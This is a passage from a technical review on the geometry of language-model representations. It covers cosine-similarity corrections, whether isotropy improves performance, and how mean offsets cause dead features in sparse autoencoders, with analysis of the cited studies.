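Subtracting each cluster's mean removes offsets that only some tokens share, such as one specific to punctuation. It also removes the differences between the cluster means. If one cluster contains sentences about sport and the other sentences about finance, a sport sentence and a finance sentence that deviate from their cluster means in the same way become identical. Two similar sentences assigned to different clusters may also end up far apart. The sample must contain enough vectors from every cluster, and new vectors must be assigned to clusters by the same rule.

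### Agreement with human ratings

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the simpler corrections make cosines agree better with human judgement. They used 4,577 word pairs from four sets of similarity ratings. Since people had rated the words without context, they averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 sentences.

Standardisation was the most reliable correction. It improved the correlation with human ratings in nearly every layer of all four models, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean also helped considerably, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with very high variance still dominated. Ranking helped in every layer, though often less than standardisation.

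Removing seven principal components worked in most layers but failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one component gave a better result for RoBERTa, but no number of removed components significantly improved the result for GPT-2.

Earlier researchers had concluded from raw cosines that the last layers of these models represent word meaning poorly. After standardisation, cosine similarities from the later layers matched human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers, or better. The later layers evidently still encoded word meaning, but a few coordinates had obscured it in the raw cosines. This test covers only averaged word vectors, so it does not show that standardisation improves comparisons between single hidden states.

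### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

Even without outliers, the scale of each coordinate may be partly arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a simple type of recommender system that represents users and items as vectors and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

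Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the items become (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine is 0.98. Using 0.1 instead of 10 gives a cosine of −0.98. There is therefore no way to tell from the predictions which cosine is correct.

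The penalty used in training determines whether the cosines are unique. A penalty on the product of the user and item matrices allows any scaling, including one that gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Separate penalties on the two matrices fix the scaling, but Steck and colleagues point out that the resulting cosines are not necessarily meaningful. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, which they did not analyse.

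If a transformer's input and output embeddings are separate, the coordinates of its final hidden states can also be rescaled without changing any prediction. For example, multiplying one gain in the last normalisation step by 10 and dividing the matching unembedding entries by 10 preserves every prediction but makes one coordinate of the normalised hidden states ten times as large. Standardisation removes this ambiguity in cosine similarity because it divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which grows by the same factor. Whitening goes further and gives the same cosines after any invertible linear transformation of the vectors.

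Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training objective causes the problem. If training forces all item vectors to have length 1, coordinates can no longer be rescaled arbitrarily, because doing so would normally violate the constraint. Normalising after training does not fix the problem, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles. The argument is good when applied to models trained to produce comparable text vectors, many of which normalise during training, but it does not help with the hidden states of ordinary language models.

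Bouhsine also claims to prove too much, because constraining vectors to length 1 fixes the scaling only if they point in sufficiently varied directions. The four corners of the square from the beginning, scaled to length 1, are (±0.71, ±0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 turns them into (±0.87, ±0.5), which still have length 1, but the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.5.

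### An inner product based on the unembedding matrix

Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used the model's output layer to choose a scale. Their work concerns the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the freedom they start from. Let $\lambda$ be the final hidden state and $\gamma_v$ the unembedding vector of token $v$. For any invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $\gamma_0$, one can replace them with

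$$\ell=A^{-\top}\lambda\qquad\qquad g_v=A(\gamma_v-\gamma_0)$$

The new logit, $\ell\cdot g_v$, equals $\lambda\cdot\gamma_v-\lambda\cdot\gamma_0$. The subtracted term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

To choose among these versions, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary independently have perpendicular directions. For example, one can change a word from male to female or from English to French without affecting the other property. Their proposed solution, the causal inner product, uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma_\gamma$ of the unembedding vectors:

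$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\gamma'$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that this equals the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding vectors. The formula does not guarantee that independent concepts are perpendicular in a real model, so the paper checks how close their inner products are to 0.

For hidden states, the corresponding product is $\lambda^\top\Sigma_\gamma\lambda'$, which contains the covariance matrix instead of its inverse. It equals the covariance, over the vocabulary, between the logits that the two hidden states produce. Dividing by their lengths under this product gives the correlation between the two sets of logits, so two hidden states count as similar if they favour the same next tokens.

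A large coordinate then matters only as much as it affects the predictions. In the 768-coordinate example, suppose the unembedding entries are uncorrelated between coordinates, and their standard deviation across the vocabulary is 0.02 for the large coordinate and 1 for the others. The large coordinate then contributes (50 × 0.02)² = 1 to the squared length, the rest contribute 767, and the cosine falls from 0.77 to 1/768. This method accounts for whether the model uses a direction, which whitening the hidden states by their own covariance ignores.

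It applies directly only to the final hidden state, because earlier ones pass through more nonlinear blocks before they affect the output. According to *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), Park and colleagues compute the covariance from tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so a rare character counts as much as "the". Weighting tokens by how often they occur would give a different inner product and different similarities.

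## Whether isotropic representations work better

Simple corrections such as standardisation make cosines between word vectors agree better with human ratings. Results like this have led many researchers to the broader conclusion that models perform better when their vectors are more isotropic. Whether that is true depends mostly on how the vectors are used. Cosine similarity uses the coordinates without reweighting them, whereas a trained classifier can learn to give small coordinates more weight and large ones less.

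### Sentence similarity from raw cosines

In a semantic textual similarity (STS) task, people rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and the model's score is the cosine between its vectors for the two sentences. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) compared several methods on seven STS datasets in *SimCSE*. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The flow and whitening methods used statistics from natural language inference sentences.

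| Sentence vectors | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first and last layers | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| The same, after a flow | 66.6 | – |
| The same, whitened | 66.3 | 61.7 |
| SimCSE, no labelled data | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| Sentence-BERT, fine-tuned on inference data | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| The same, whitened | 77.0 | 76.6 |
| SimCSE, trained on inference data | 81.6 | 82.5 |

Without a correction, BERT scored below 61.3, the score from averaging the much older GloVe word vectors. Whitening and flows each added about ten points, so flows, which are nonlinear, were hardly better for this purpose than whitening, which is linear.

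Whitening helps less after fine-tuning. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening's effect on STS varies between models, and conjectures that it works only before fine-tuning. The Sentence-BERT rows are a counterexample, although the gain is only about two points.

### How contrastive training spreads vectors out

SimCSE, the method that Gao, Yao and Chen introduced, changes the model instead of correcting its output. It runs each sentence through the model twice with dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero, so the two resulting vectors $h_i$ and $h_i'$ differ slightly. For a batch of $N$ sentences, the loss for sentence $i$ is

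$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_i,h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(h_i,h_j')/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between cosines. Training pulls the two versions of a sentence together and pushes different sentences apart. The version with labelled data instead pulls each sentence towards one that follows from it, and pushes it away from one that contradicts it.

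Wang and Isola had proposed two measures for this kind of training in 2020. One is uniformity, the measure of spread described earlier. The other is alignment, the average squared distance between the unit-length vectors of two related texts:

$$\ell_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2$$

Lower values are better for both alignment and uniformity. If all vectors were identical, both would be 0, which is the best possible alignment but the worst possible uniformity. Evenly spread vectors in hundreds of dimensions have a uniformity of about −4. *Self-Adaptive Reconstruction with Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Embeddings* (2024) reports an alignment of 0.213 and a uniformity of −2.618 for a SimCSE model. These values imply that the average cosine is 0.89 between related sentences and at most 0.35 between random ones.

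Gao, Yao and Chen found that whitening and flows greatly improved BERT's uniformity but worsened its alignment. Their own method, SimCSE, improved uniformity while keeping alignment steady. When they gave both copies of a sentence the same dropout pattern, which makes the two vectors identical, uniformity still improved greatly, but alignment deteriorated and the score on one development set fell from 82.5 to 43.6. Spreading the vectors out is therefore not enough, because similar sentences also have to stay close together.

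Gao, Yao and Chen's measurements are evidence that contrastive training flattens the singular values of the sentence vectors, but their proof does not establish this. Pushing sentences apart lowers an upper bound on the sum of all dot products, $\sum_{i,j}h_i\cdot h_j$. If every dot product is positive, this sum is at least as large as the top eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products, so they conclude that the top eigenvalue must fall. But the eigenvalues for $m$ vectors of length 1 add up to $m$, so the top one can never exceed $m$. The sum is always above $m$ when the dot products are positive, so it never gives a tighter limit. The argument does apply to the mean offset, because the sum equals $m^2$ times the squared length of the mean vector.

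Most of the benefit of spreading the vectors out seems to come early in training. *SemCSE* (2025) reports that performance peaked after about 1,000 steps of unsupervised SimCSE training, and suggests that training saturates once uniformity is good enough.

Large language models can also improve at this task without becoming much more isotropic. In tests by Chen and colleagues, averaging the token vectors of Llama 2 7B gave a score of 46.7. The one-word prompt described earlier raised this to 70.0, although it improved uniformity only slightly and did not improve the partition score.

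### Fine-tuning with isotropy penalties

In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding and colleagues tested the cosine penalty, two versions of spectrum control, and flows while fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on GLUE, though they applied flows only to BERT. Two of the 100 comparisons with an uncorrected model showed a significant improvement, about as many as chance would produce.

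One of the two was RoBERTa's accuracy on WNLI, a small test of pronoun resolution, which rose from 54.5% to 57.3% with spectrum control. Several other models with spectrum control scored exactly 56.3% in all three runs, probably by giving the same answer to every question, and RoBERTa's 57.3% is only one percentage point higher.

Ding and colleagues also tested translation and summarisation. In German-to-English translation, spectrum control raised the model's partition score from 0.89 to 1.00, but quality fell from 22.8 to 16.3 BLEU. Summarisation became slightly worse. They concluded that performance falls as isotropy rises, and advised against using these methods to improve performance.

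The advice is sound, but the conclusion about isotropy goes further than the evidence. Spectrum control forces the singular values of a trained output matrix towards values chosen in advance, which could erase useful information whether or not the result is isotropic. The partition score also rises when vectors merely become shorter. The cosine penalty and the flows hardly changed the partition score in translation or summarisation, so those tests provide little evidence of what more isotropy would do.

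### Tight clusters and even variance

Clustering groups texts by the distances between their vectors, without labels. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) studied how anisotropy affects clustering in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, and later papers summarise their findings with different emphasis. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites them for the claim that more isotropy does not necessarily improve clustering. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, credit them with the stronger finding that high anisotropy produces good clusters, and offer a mathematical explanation.

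They measure clusters with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It reaches 1 when every group collapses to a single point. Mickus and colleagues replace the silhouette score and isotropy with two simpler sums over all pairs of points:

$$O_S=\sum_{x,y}s(x,y)\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2\qquad\qquad O_I=\sum_{x,y}\lVert x-y\rVert^2$$

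Here $s(x,y)$ is −1 for two points in the same group and +1 otherwise. Good clustering requires small distances within groups, but $O_I$ grows with every distance. Mickus and colleagues conclude that the two goals are compatible only if no two points share a label.

Two clusters in a plane illustrate the conflict. The first contains the points $(5, h)$ and $(5, -h)$, and the second contains $(-5, h)$ and $(-5, -h)$.

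| $h$ | Variances | IsoScore | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 25 and 1 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 and 25 | 1 | 0.17 |

The variance between the clusters lies along one direction. Variance in the other direction has to come from within the clusters, so making the variance more equal across the two directions also makes the clusters looser.

However, the conflict is less general than Mickus and colleagues claim. Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle reach a silhouette score of 1, and they also reach an IsoScore of 1 because their variance is equal in both directions. The derivation fails here because it drops a divisor, the length of the vector of variances. Without it, $O_I$ measures the size of the cloud instead of how evenly it spreads, so doubling every coordinate quadruples $O_I$ without changing IsoScore.

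Counting directions fixes the argument. If $K$ groups each collapse to a point, their variance covers at most $K-1$ directions, so in $d$ dimensions IsoScore cannot exceed $(K-2)/(d-1)$. With 768 dimensions, the limit is 0 for two groups and about 0.01 for ten. Most classification tasks have few classes, so the conflict applies to them.

To test their account, Mickus and colleagues trained linear classifiers on four tasks and let training adjust the vectors as well. Silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. Correlations this strong are unsurprising when both quantities move steadily in one direction during training. The experiment also used only training data, so it does not show that tighter clusters improve predictions on new texts. In the table above, a classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate is right for every value of $h$.

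### A penalty that lowers isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff used IsoScore* to change isotropy in either direction during fine-tuning. Their method, I-STAR, adds a term to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^*)$$

A positive $\lambda$ rewards isotropy and a negative one penalises it. They fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, including sentiment, inference, paraphrase detection and question answering, and averaged each result over five random seeds. The best $\lambda$ was negative for all 27 combinations of model and task. The table compares those models with ordinary fine-tuning, in points on each task's scale.

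| Model | Tasks improved | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6 of 9 | +0.50 | +1.22 (RTE, inference) | −0.16 (STS-B, sentence similarity) |
| BERT | 8 of 9 | +0.31 | +0.74 (SQuAD, question answering) | −0.08 (QQP, duplicate questions) |
| DistilBERT | 7 of 9 | +0.25 | +1.23 (RTE, inference) | −1.15 (QNLI, inference) |

These gains are small, and many are no larger than the variation between seeds. Rudman and Eickhoff also chose the best of up to 24 extra settings for I-STAR in each combination, and picking the best of many noisy results would raise the reported scores even if the penalty did nothing. The consistent sign of $\lambda$ is better evidence, since noise alone should have favoured a positive value about half the time.

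STS-B is also one of the seven datasets on which whitening improved raw cosines. But when a fine-tuned model predicted the similarity rating, penalising isotropy improved the result for BERT and DistilBERT and slightly worsened it for ALBERT. The benefit of isotropy for raw cosines therefore does not carry over to every method of judging similarity.

Rudman and Eickhoff note that fine-tuning leaves little time for large changes to a model's representations. Their results do not show whether a model trained from the start with isotropic vectors would do worse.

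### Geometry across 108 trained models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) asked whether geometry predicts how well a language model performs. They trained 108 small models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied the amount of data, batch size, learning rate and weight decay. For each model, they measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix as a share of its maximum.

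Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%. The worst models did not have the lowest effective rank.

Training settings explain many of the exceptions. Larger batches consistently raised the effective rank, but the loss was lowest at a medium batch size. Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, yet the smallest models performed best with weak decay. Loss on text similar to the training data predicted performance on other kinds of text better than effective rank did.

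The loss of some small Pythia models gets worse towards the end of training, and earlier researchers had blamed this on low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched the smallest Pythia model in nearly every respect, and neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained with less data and smaller batches, had a much lower rank, but its performance did not decline either. Low rank was harmful when they stored the weights at lower precision. Some of the smallest models, which had performed well despite a very low rank, then deteriorated severely.

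They also computed average cosine and the partition score, and neither reliably predicted performance. The partition score varied mainly with weight decay. Weak weight decay lets embeddings grow longer, and greater length alone can lower the score, although Kulkarni and colleagues call it independent of magnitude.

These models are tiny by current standards, and effective rank varied less with batch size in the larger ones. The results still show that isotropy and performance can correlate because both depend on the same training settings.

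### What a linear classifier can undo

Isotropy matters most when one compares vectors directly, because a linear classifier can compensate for any invertible linear distortion. Suppose a classifier gives the vector $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$, and someone replaces $x$ with $x'=A(x-\mu)$, where $A$ is invertible. The classifier can produce exactly the same scores from the new vectors:

$$w'=A^{-\top}w,\qquad b'=b+w\cdot\mu\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w'\cdot x'+b'=w\cdot x+b$$

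Whitening is a transformation of this kind, so it neither adds nor removes anything a linear classifier could use, but it can still affect training. If a useful coordinate varies by only 0.01, a classifier needs a weight of 100 to turn that into a difference of 1, and a penalty on large weights discourages this. Whitening rescales the coordinate so that a smaller weight is enough, but it also makes it easier for the classifier to fit noise in directions with little variance. This may be why *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* advises against it for classification.

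Cosine similarity and ordinary clustering have no weights to adjust, so the scale of each direction affects their results. Whether whitening helps them depends on whether the large directions reflect the distinction of interest. In the two-cluster example with $h$ = 1, the large direction separates the groups, and whitening lowers the silhouette score from 0.80 to 0.17. If the tokens are instead (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), grouped by the sign of the second coordinate, the first coordinate is an outlier dimension that obscures the groups, and whitening raises the score from −0.45 to 0.17.

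## Mean offsets and dead features in sparse autoencoders

A linear classifier can compensate for a mean offset by changing its bias. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has a bias that could absorb the offset, but this can take millions of training steps. Until then, the offset can keep most of the SAE's features from ever activating.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Models seem to represent more concepts than they have coordinates, so several concepts have to share each coordinate. An SAE tries to separate them by rewriting an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of $n$ directions, with $n$ larger than $d$:

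$$p=W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\qquad z=f(p)\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Each feature has one direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder computes a score $p_i$ for feature $i$, called its pre-activation, and the function $f$ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each remaining feature by that feature's activation $z_i$ and adds up the results. The bias $b$ shifts the input before encoding and shifts the output back.

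The main types of SAE differ in $f$ and in the training loss.

| Type | Activation $z_i$ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $p_i$ if positive, otherwise 0 | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$ |
| TopK | $p_i$ if among the $k$ largest, otherwise 0 | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ |
| JumpReLU | $p_i$ if above a learned threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,\cdot$ (number of active features) |

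The penalty in the ReLU version makes activations too small. If $x$ is 3 times one dictionary direction of length 1, the loss is $(3-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=3-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda$ = 1, the SAE reconstructs only 2.5 of the 3. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by fixing the number of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the number of active features instead of their size. A tiny change in a feature's activation threshold usually changes no activation, so they estimate the threshold's gradient from pre-activations in a narrow window around it.

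A feature is dead if it never activates. It then contributes nothing to the reconstruction and receives no gradient, so training cannot revive it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

The share of dead features also depends on the model. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on several kinds of model. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from about 20% to over 80% depending on the layer.

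### How the offset decides which features activate

An SAE's biases usually start at zero, so a feature with encoder weights $w$ initially has the pre-activation

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot\mu+w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the token's content. In the earlier example, one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a constant +10, while the rest of the sum typically contributes about 1 in either direction, so the feature activates on every token. With a weight of −0.01, it would get −10 and never activate.

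Simon and colleagues call the second feature "dead-by-ReLU". They call a feature "dead-by-TopK" if it has positive pre-activations but never activates in a TopK SAE, because features more closely aligned with the mean have larger pre-activations on every token.

### Predicting the death rate

The number of dead features depends on $\gamma=\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, the measure of the offset introduced earlier. The derivation treats the varying part of the pre-activation as normally distributed.

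1. The initial encoder weights are random vectors of length 1. The constant part $w\cdot\mu$ therefore differs between features, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt d$.
2. A typical token is at a distance of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ from the mean, so the varying part has a standard deviation of about $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$.
3. Among $N$ tokens, the largest varying part is about $C$ standard deviations above zero, where $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $N$ = 100,000, $C$ = 4.26.
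4. A feature is dead by ReLU if even this largest value cannot lift it above zero, which means that its constant part is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt d$. Dividing by the standard deviation from step 1 gives the share of such features:

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a feature has to reach the top $k$ of $n$ features. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts largely determine the ranking, so the score needed is nearly the same for every token. It is $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations of the constant part. Using this score instead of zero in step 4 gives

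$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For example, if $\gamma$ = 8, $k$ = 64 and $n$ = 8,192, then $C/\gamma$ = 0.53 and $t_k$ = 2.42. The first formula gives $\Phi(-0.53)$ ≈ 30% and the second gives $\Phi(1.89)$ ≈ 97%. The 97% includes the 30%, because in this example a feature that never rises above zero cannot reach the top 64.

| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
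|---|---|---|
| 3 (cloud A) | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

Neither formula contains the number of coordinates, and $\gamma$ depends only on the lengths of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. An offset spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates would therefore kill as many features as one of the same length concentrated in outlier dimensions, which Simon and colleagues identify as the cause of the deaths. An outlier dimension whose values average zero would lower the predicted death rates, because it lengthens $\sigma$ but not $\mu$.

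### The test on 454 layers

On synthetic data with a controlled offset, death rates rose steadily with $\gamma$ and closely followed the ReLU formula. The TopK formula was accurate for $\gamma$ above 3. Simon and colleagues then measured 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. (Layers of the same model resemble each other, so this is less evidence than 454 independent cases would be.)

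They applied LayerNorm to each token before calculating $\gamma$, because the length of a token's activation vector does not affect which features rank highest on it. This step matters most for image models. Without it, the correlation between $\gamma$ and dead features across the layers of DINOv3-7B was −0.61, so layers with a higher $\gamma$ seemed to have fewer dead features.

The ReLU formula overestimates the number of dead features when activations have heavy tails. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 values was typically 8 standard deviations from the mean, rather than the 4.3 expected without heavy tails, so some tokens could activate features that the formula counts as dead. Heavy tails probably also explain why 83% of ESM3's features were dead at the start, rather than the 97% the formula predicts, if the 83% was measured in layer 24, where $\gamma$ is about 8.

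### Why training repairs the damage so slowly

Since dead features get no gradient, they can revive only if other parameters change. Features that are dead because TopK never selects them revive fairly quickly. The features that TopK selects on every token first grow to reproduce the mean and later shrink, which lets others into the top $k$. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ = 20, this took about 200,000 steps.

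Features that are dead by ReLU can revive only as the bias absorbs the offset. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these features never revived. With normal training, the bias absorbed about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps for $\gamma$ up to 5. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it absorbed only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps.

The bias learns the mean slowly for two reasons. The gradient of an encoder weight is proportional to the size of its input, so features can reproduce a large mean through small changes in their weights, whereas the bias itself has to move all the way to the mean. Once the features have reproduced the mean, little error remains to change the bias further. With all the features frozen, the bias captured about 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps, but with normal training it captured only 87% after a million steps.

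Recovery therefore depends on the actual length of the mean vector as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead features, but the mean vector has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead in AlphaFold3 and 83% in ESM3. The length matters because Adam moves a parameter by only roughly 100 in 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

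The most common way to reduce dead features is AuxK, an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues introduced. It trains the dead features with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct what the active features missed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts AuxK to transcoders, which use a similar dictionary to predict a block's output from its input.

AuxK helps by keeping many features active that would otherwise fall below zero when the dominant features shrink. It does not revive features that were dead by ReLU from the start, because the loss in the version that Simon and colleagues tested passes pre-activations through ReLU, so negative ones still get no gradient. It also does not speed up the bias. AuxK made a large difference for $\gamma$ between 10 and 20 but almost none at 30, where most of the dead features had never been active.

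Dead features can persist for other reasons. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, reports that dead features become more common when only about 15 features can be active at once, even with the auxiliary loss. Those features still activated occasionally, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

### Starting the bias at the centre

The simplest remedy is to start $b$ at $\mu$ instead of zero. The constant part of every pre-activation is then zero, so the offset cannot cause dead features. This reduced the initial share of dead features from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training, about 25% after training with AuxK, and almost none after training with centring.

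Simon and colleagues also tested whether the additional features were useful. For 187 known biological concepts, such as types of protein region, they counted how many had at least one matching feature in ESM3. A match required an F1 score above 0.7, meaning the feature found most instances of the concept with few false alarms.

| Features in the SAE | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
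|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred SAE found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. The comparison did not include an SAE with AuxK, so the advantage over common practice may be smaller.

As with cosine similarity, a few extremely long token vectors can shift the mean so far that subtracting it gives all the other vectors a new offset. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so distant points influence it much more. Weiszfeld's algorithm finds the geometric median by repeatedly averaging the vectors, weighting each in inverse proportion to its distance from the previous estimate. *Breaking the Block* (2025) uses the same algorithm to initialise SAEs for language models.

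In 15 of the 19 models, the two centres were nearly the same. The table shows the initial share of dead features for the other four, each at the layer where the choice of centre mattered most.

| Model and layer | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
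| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Researchers have centred activations in different ways. Gao and colleagues initialised the bias to the geometric median, while *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, initialised it to zero.

For language models, centring seems to bring little benefit. GPT-2 and Pythia have a low $\gamma$, and centring hardly changed the final death rates of their SAEs. SAEs for some ModernBERT layers start with many dead features, but Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead features on every language model for which they ran full training. But the only language models they tested were GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, which is an encoder. Whether centring matters for a recent model such as Llama or Qwen depends on its $\gamma$, which one can measure from a single batch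 of activations.

Centring also cannot stop features from dying because of training itself. In a centred ReLU SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, a strong sparsity penalty killed about 80% of the features, even though none were dead at the start. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead features in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. Its method, which constrains the SAE's weights during training, brought the share close to zero on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

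### When a few directions hold nearly all the variance

Cloud B from the section on metrics has no mean offset, but its first coordinate has a standard deviation of 30 and the others have 1. A feature with a weight of 0.2 on the first coordinate has pre-activations with a standard deviation of about 6. For a second feature with a weight of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1. The second feature will rarely reach the top $k$, although both features have the same average pre-activation.

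This happens in Evo1, a model of DNA, where 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. Centring reduced the initial share of dead features from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. Standardising each coordinate reduced the initial share to 49%, and whitening, which also removes correlations, reduced it to zero. A few tokens with massive activations can concentrate the variance just as strongly in a few directions, and centring does not correct that either.

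Simon and colleagues recommend whitening if the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. This threshold produces some false alarms. Of the eight models whose worst layer fell below it, three had at most 2.3% dead features after centring alone.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) also found that dead features are more common when activations occupy few directions, but did not establish why. Its remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, leaves the data unchanged and initializes all the features within the strongest principal components. On Evo1, this prevented dead features only when it used one or two components. All 8,192 features then start on one line or in one plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

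### Whitening and the quality of features

Whitening may improve an SAE's features even when few of them are dead. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested this on one middle layer of Pythia-160M and one of Gemma-2-2B. They estimated the mean and covariance matrix from 20,480 activations for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma, then trained SAEs on the whitened vectors. They reversed the whitening before calculating the reconstruction error.

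The evaluation used five scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The first two measure reconstruction: how well the model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the original activations, and how much of the variance the SAE explains. The third, sparse probing, measures how accurately a single feature predicts the answers to yes-or-no questions about a text. The fourth measures whether deleting a few features removes a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. The fifth measures whether deleting the features for one class leaves other classes intact.

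| Score | ReLU, before → after whitening | TopK, before → after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of text | 0.980 → 0.954 | 0.990 → 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 → 0.772 | 0.837 → 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 → 0.812 | 0.754 → 0.809 |
| Removing misleading associations | 0.176 → 0.271 | 0.311 → 0.304 (not significant) |
| Deleting one class selectively | 0.021 → 0.098 | 0.141 → 0.152 (not significant) |

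Sparse probing improved for both types, and both reconstruction scores fell. The last two scores rose significantly only for ReLU SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt report the second increase as 372%, but the baseline was near zero. Whitened ReLU SAEs still scored lower on both tests than unwhitened TopK SAEs. Whitening therefore seems to correct a weakness of ReLU SAEs that TopK SAEs mostly do not have.

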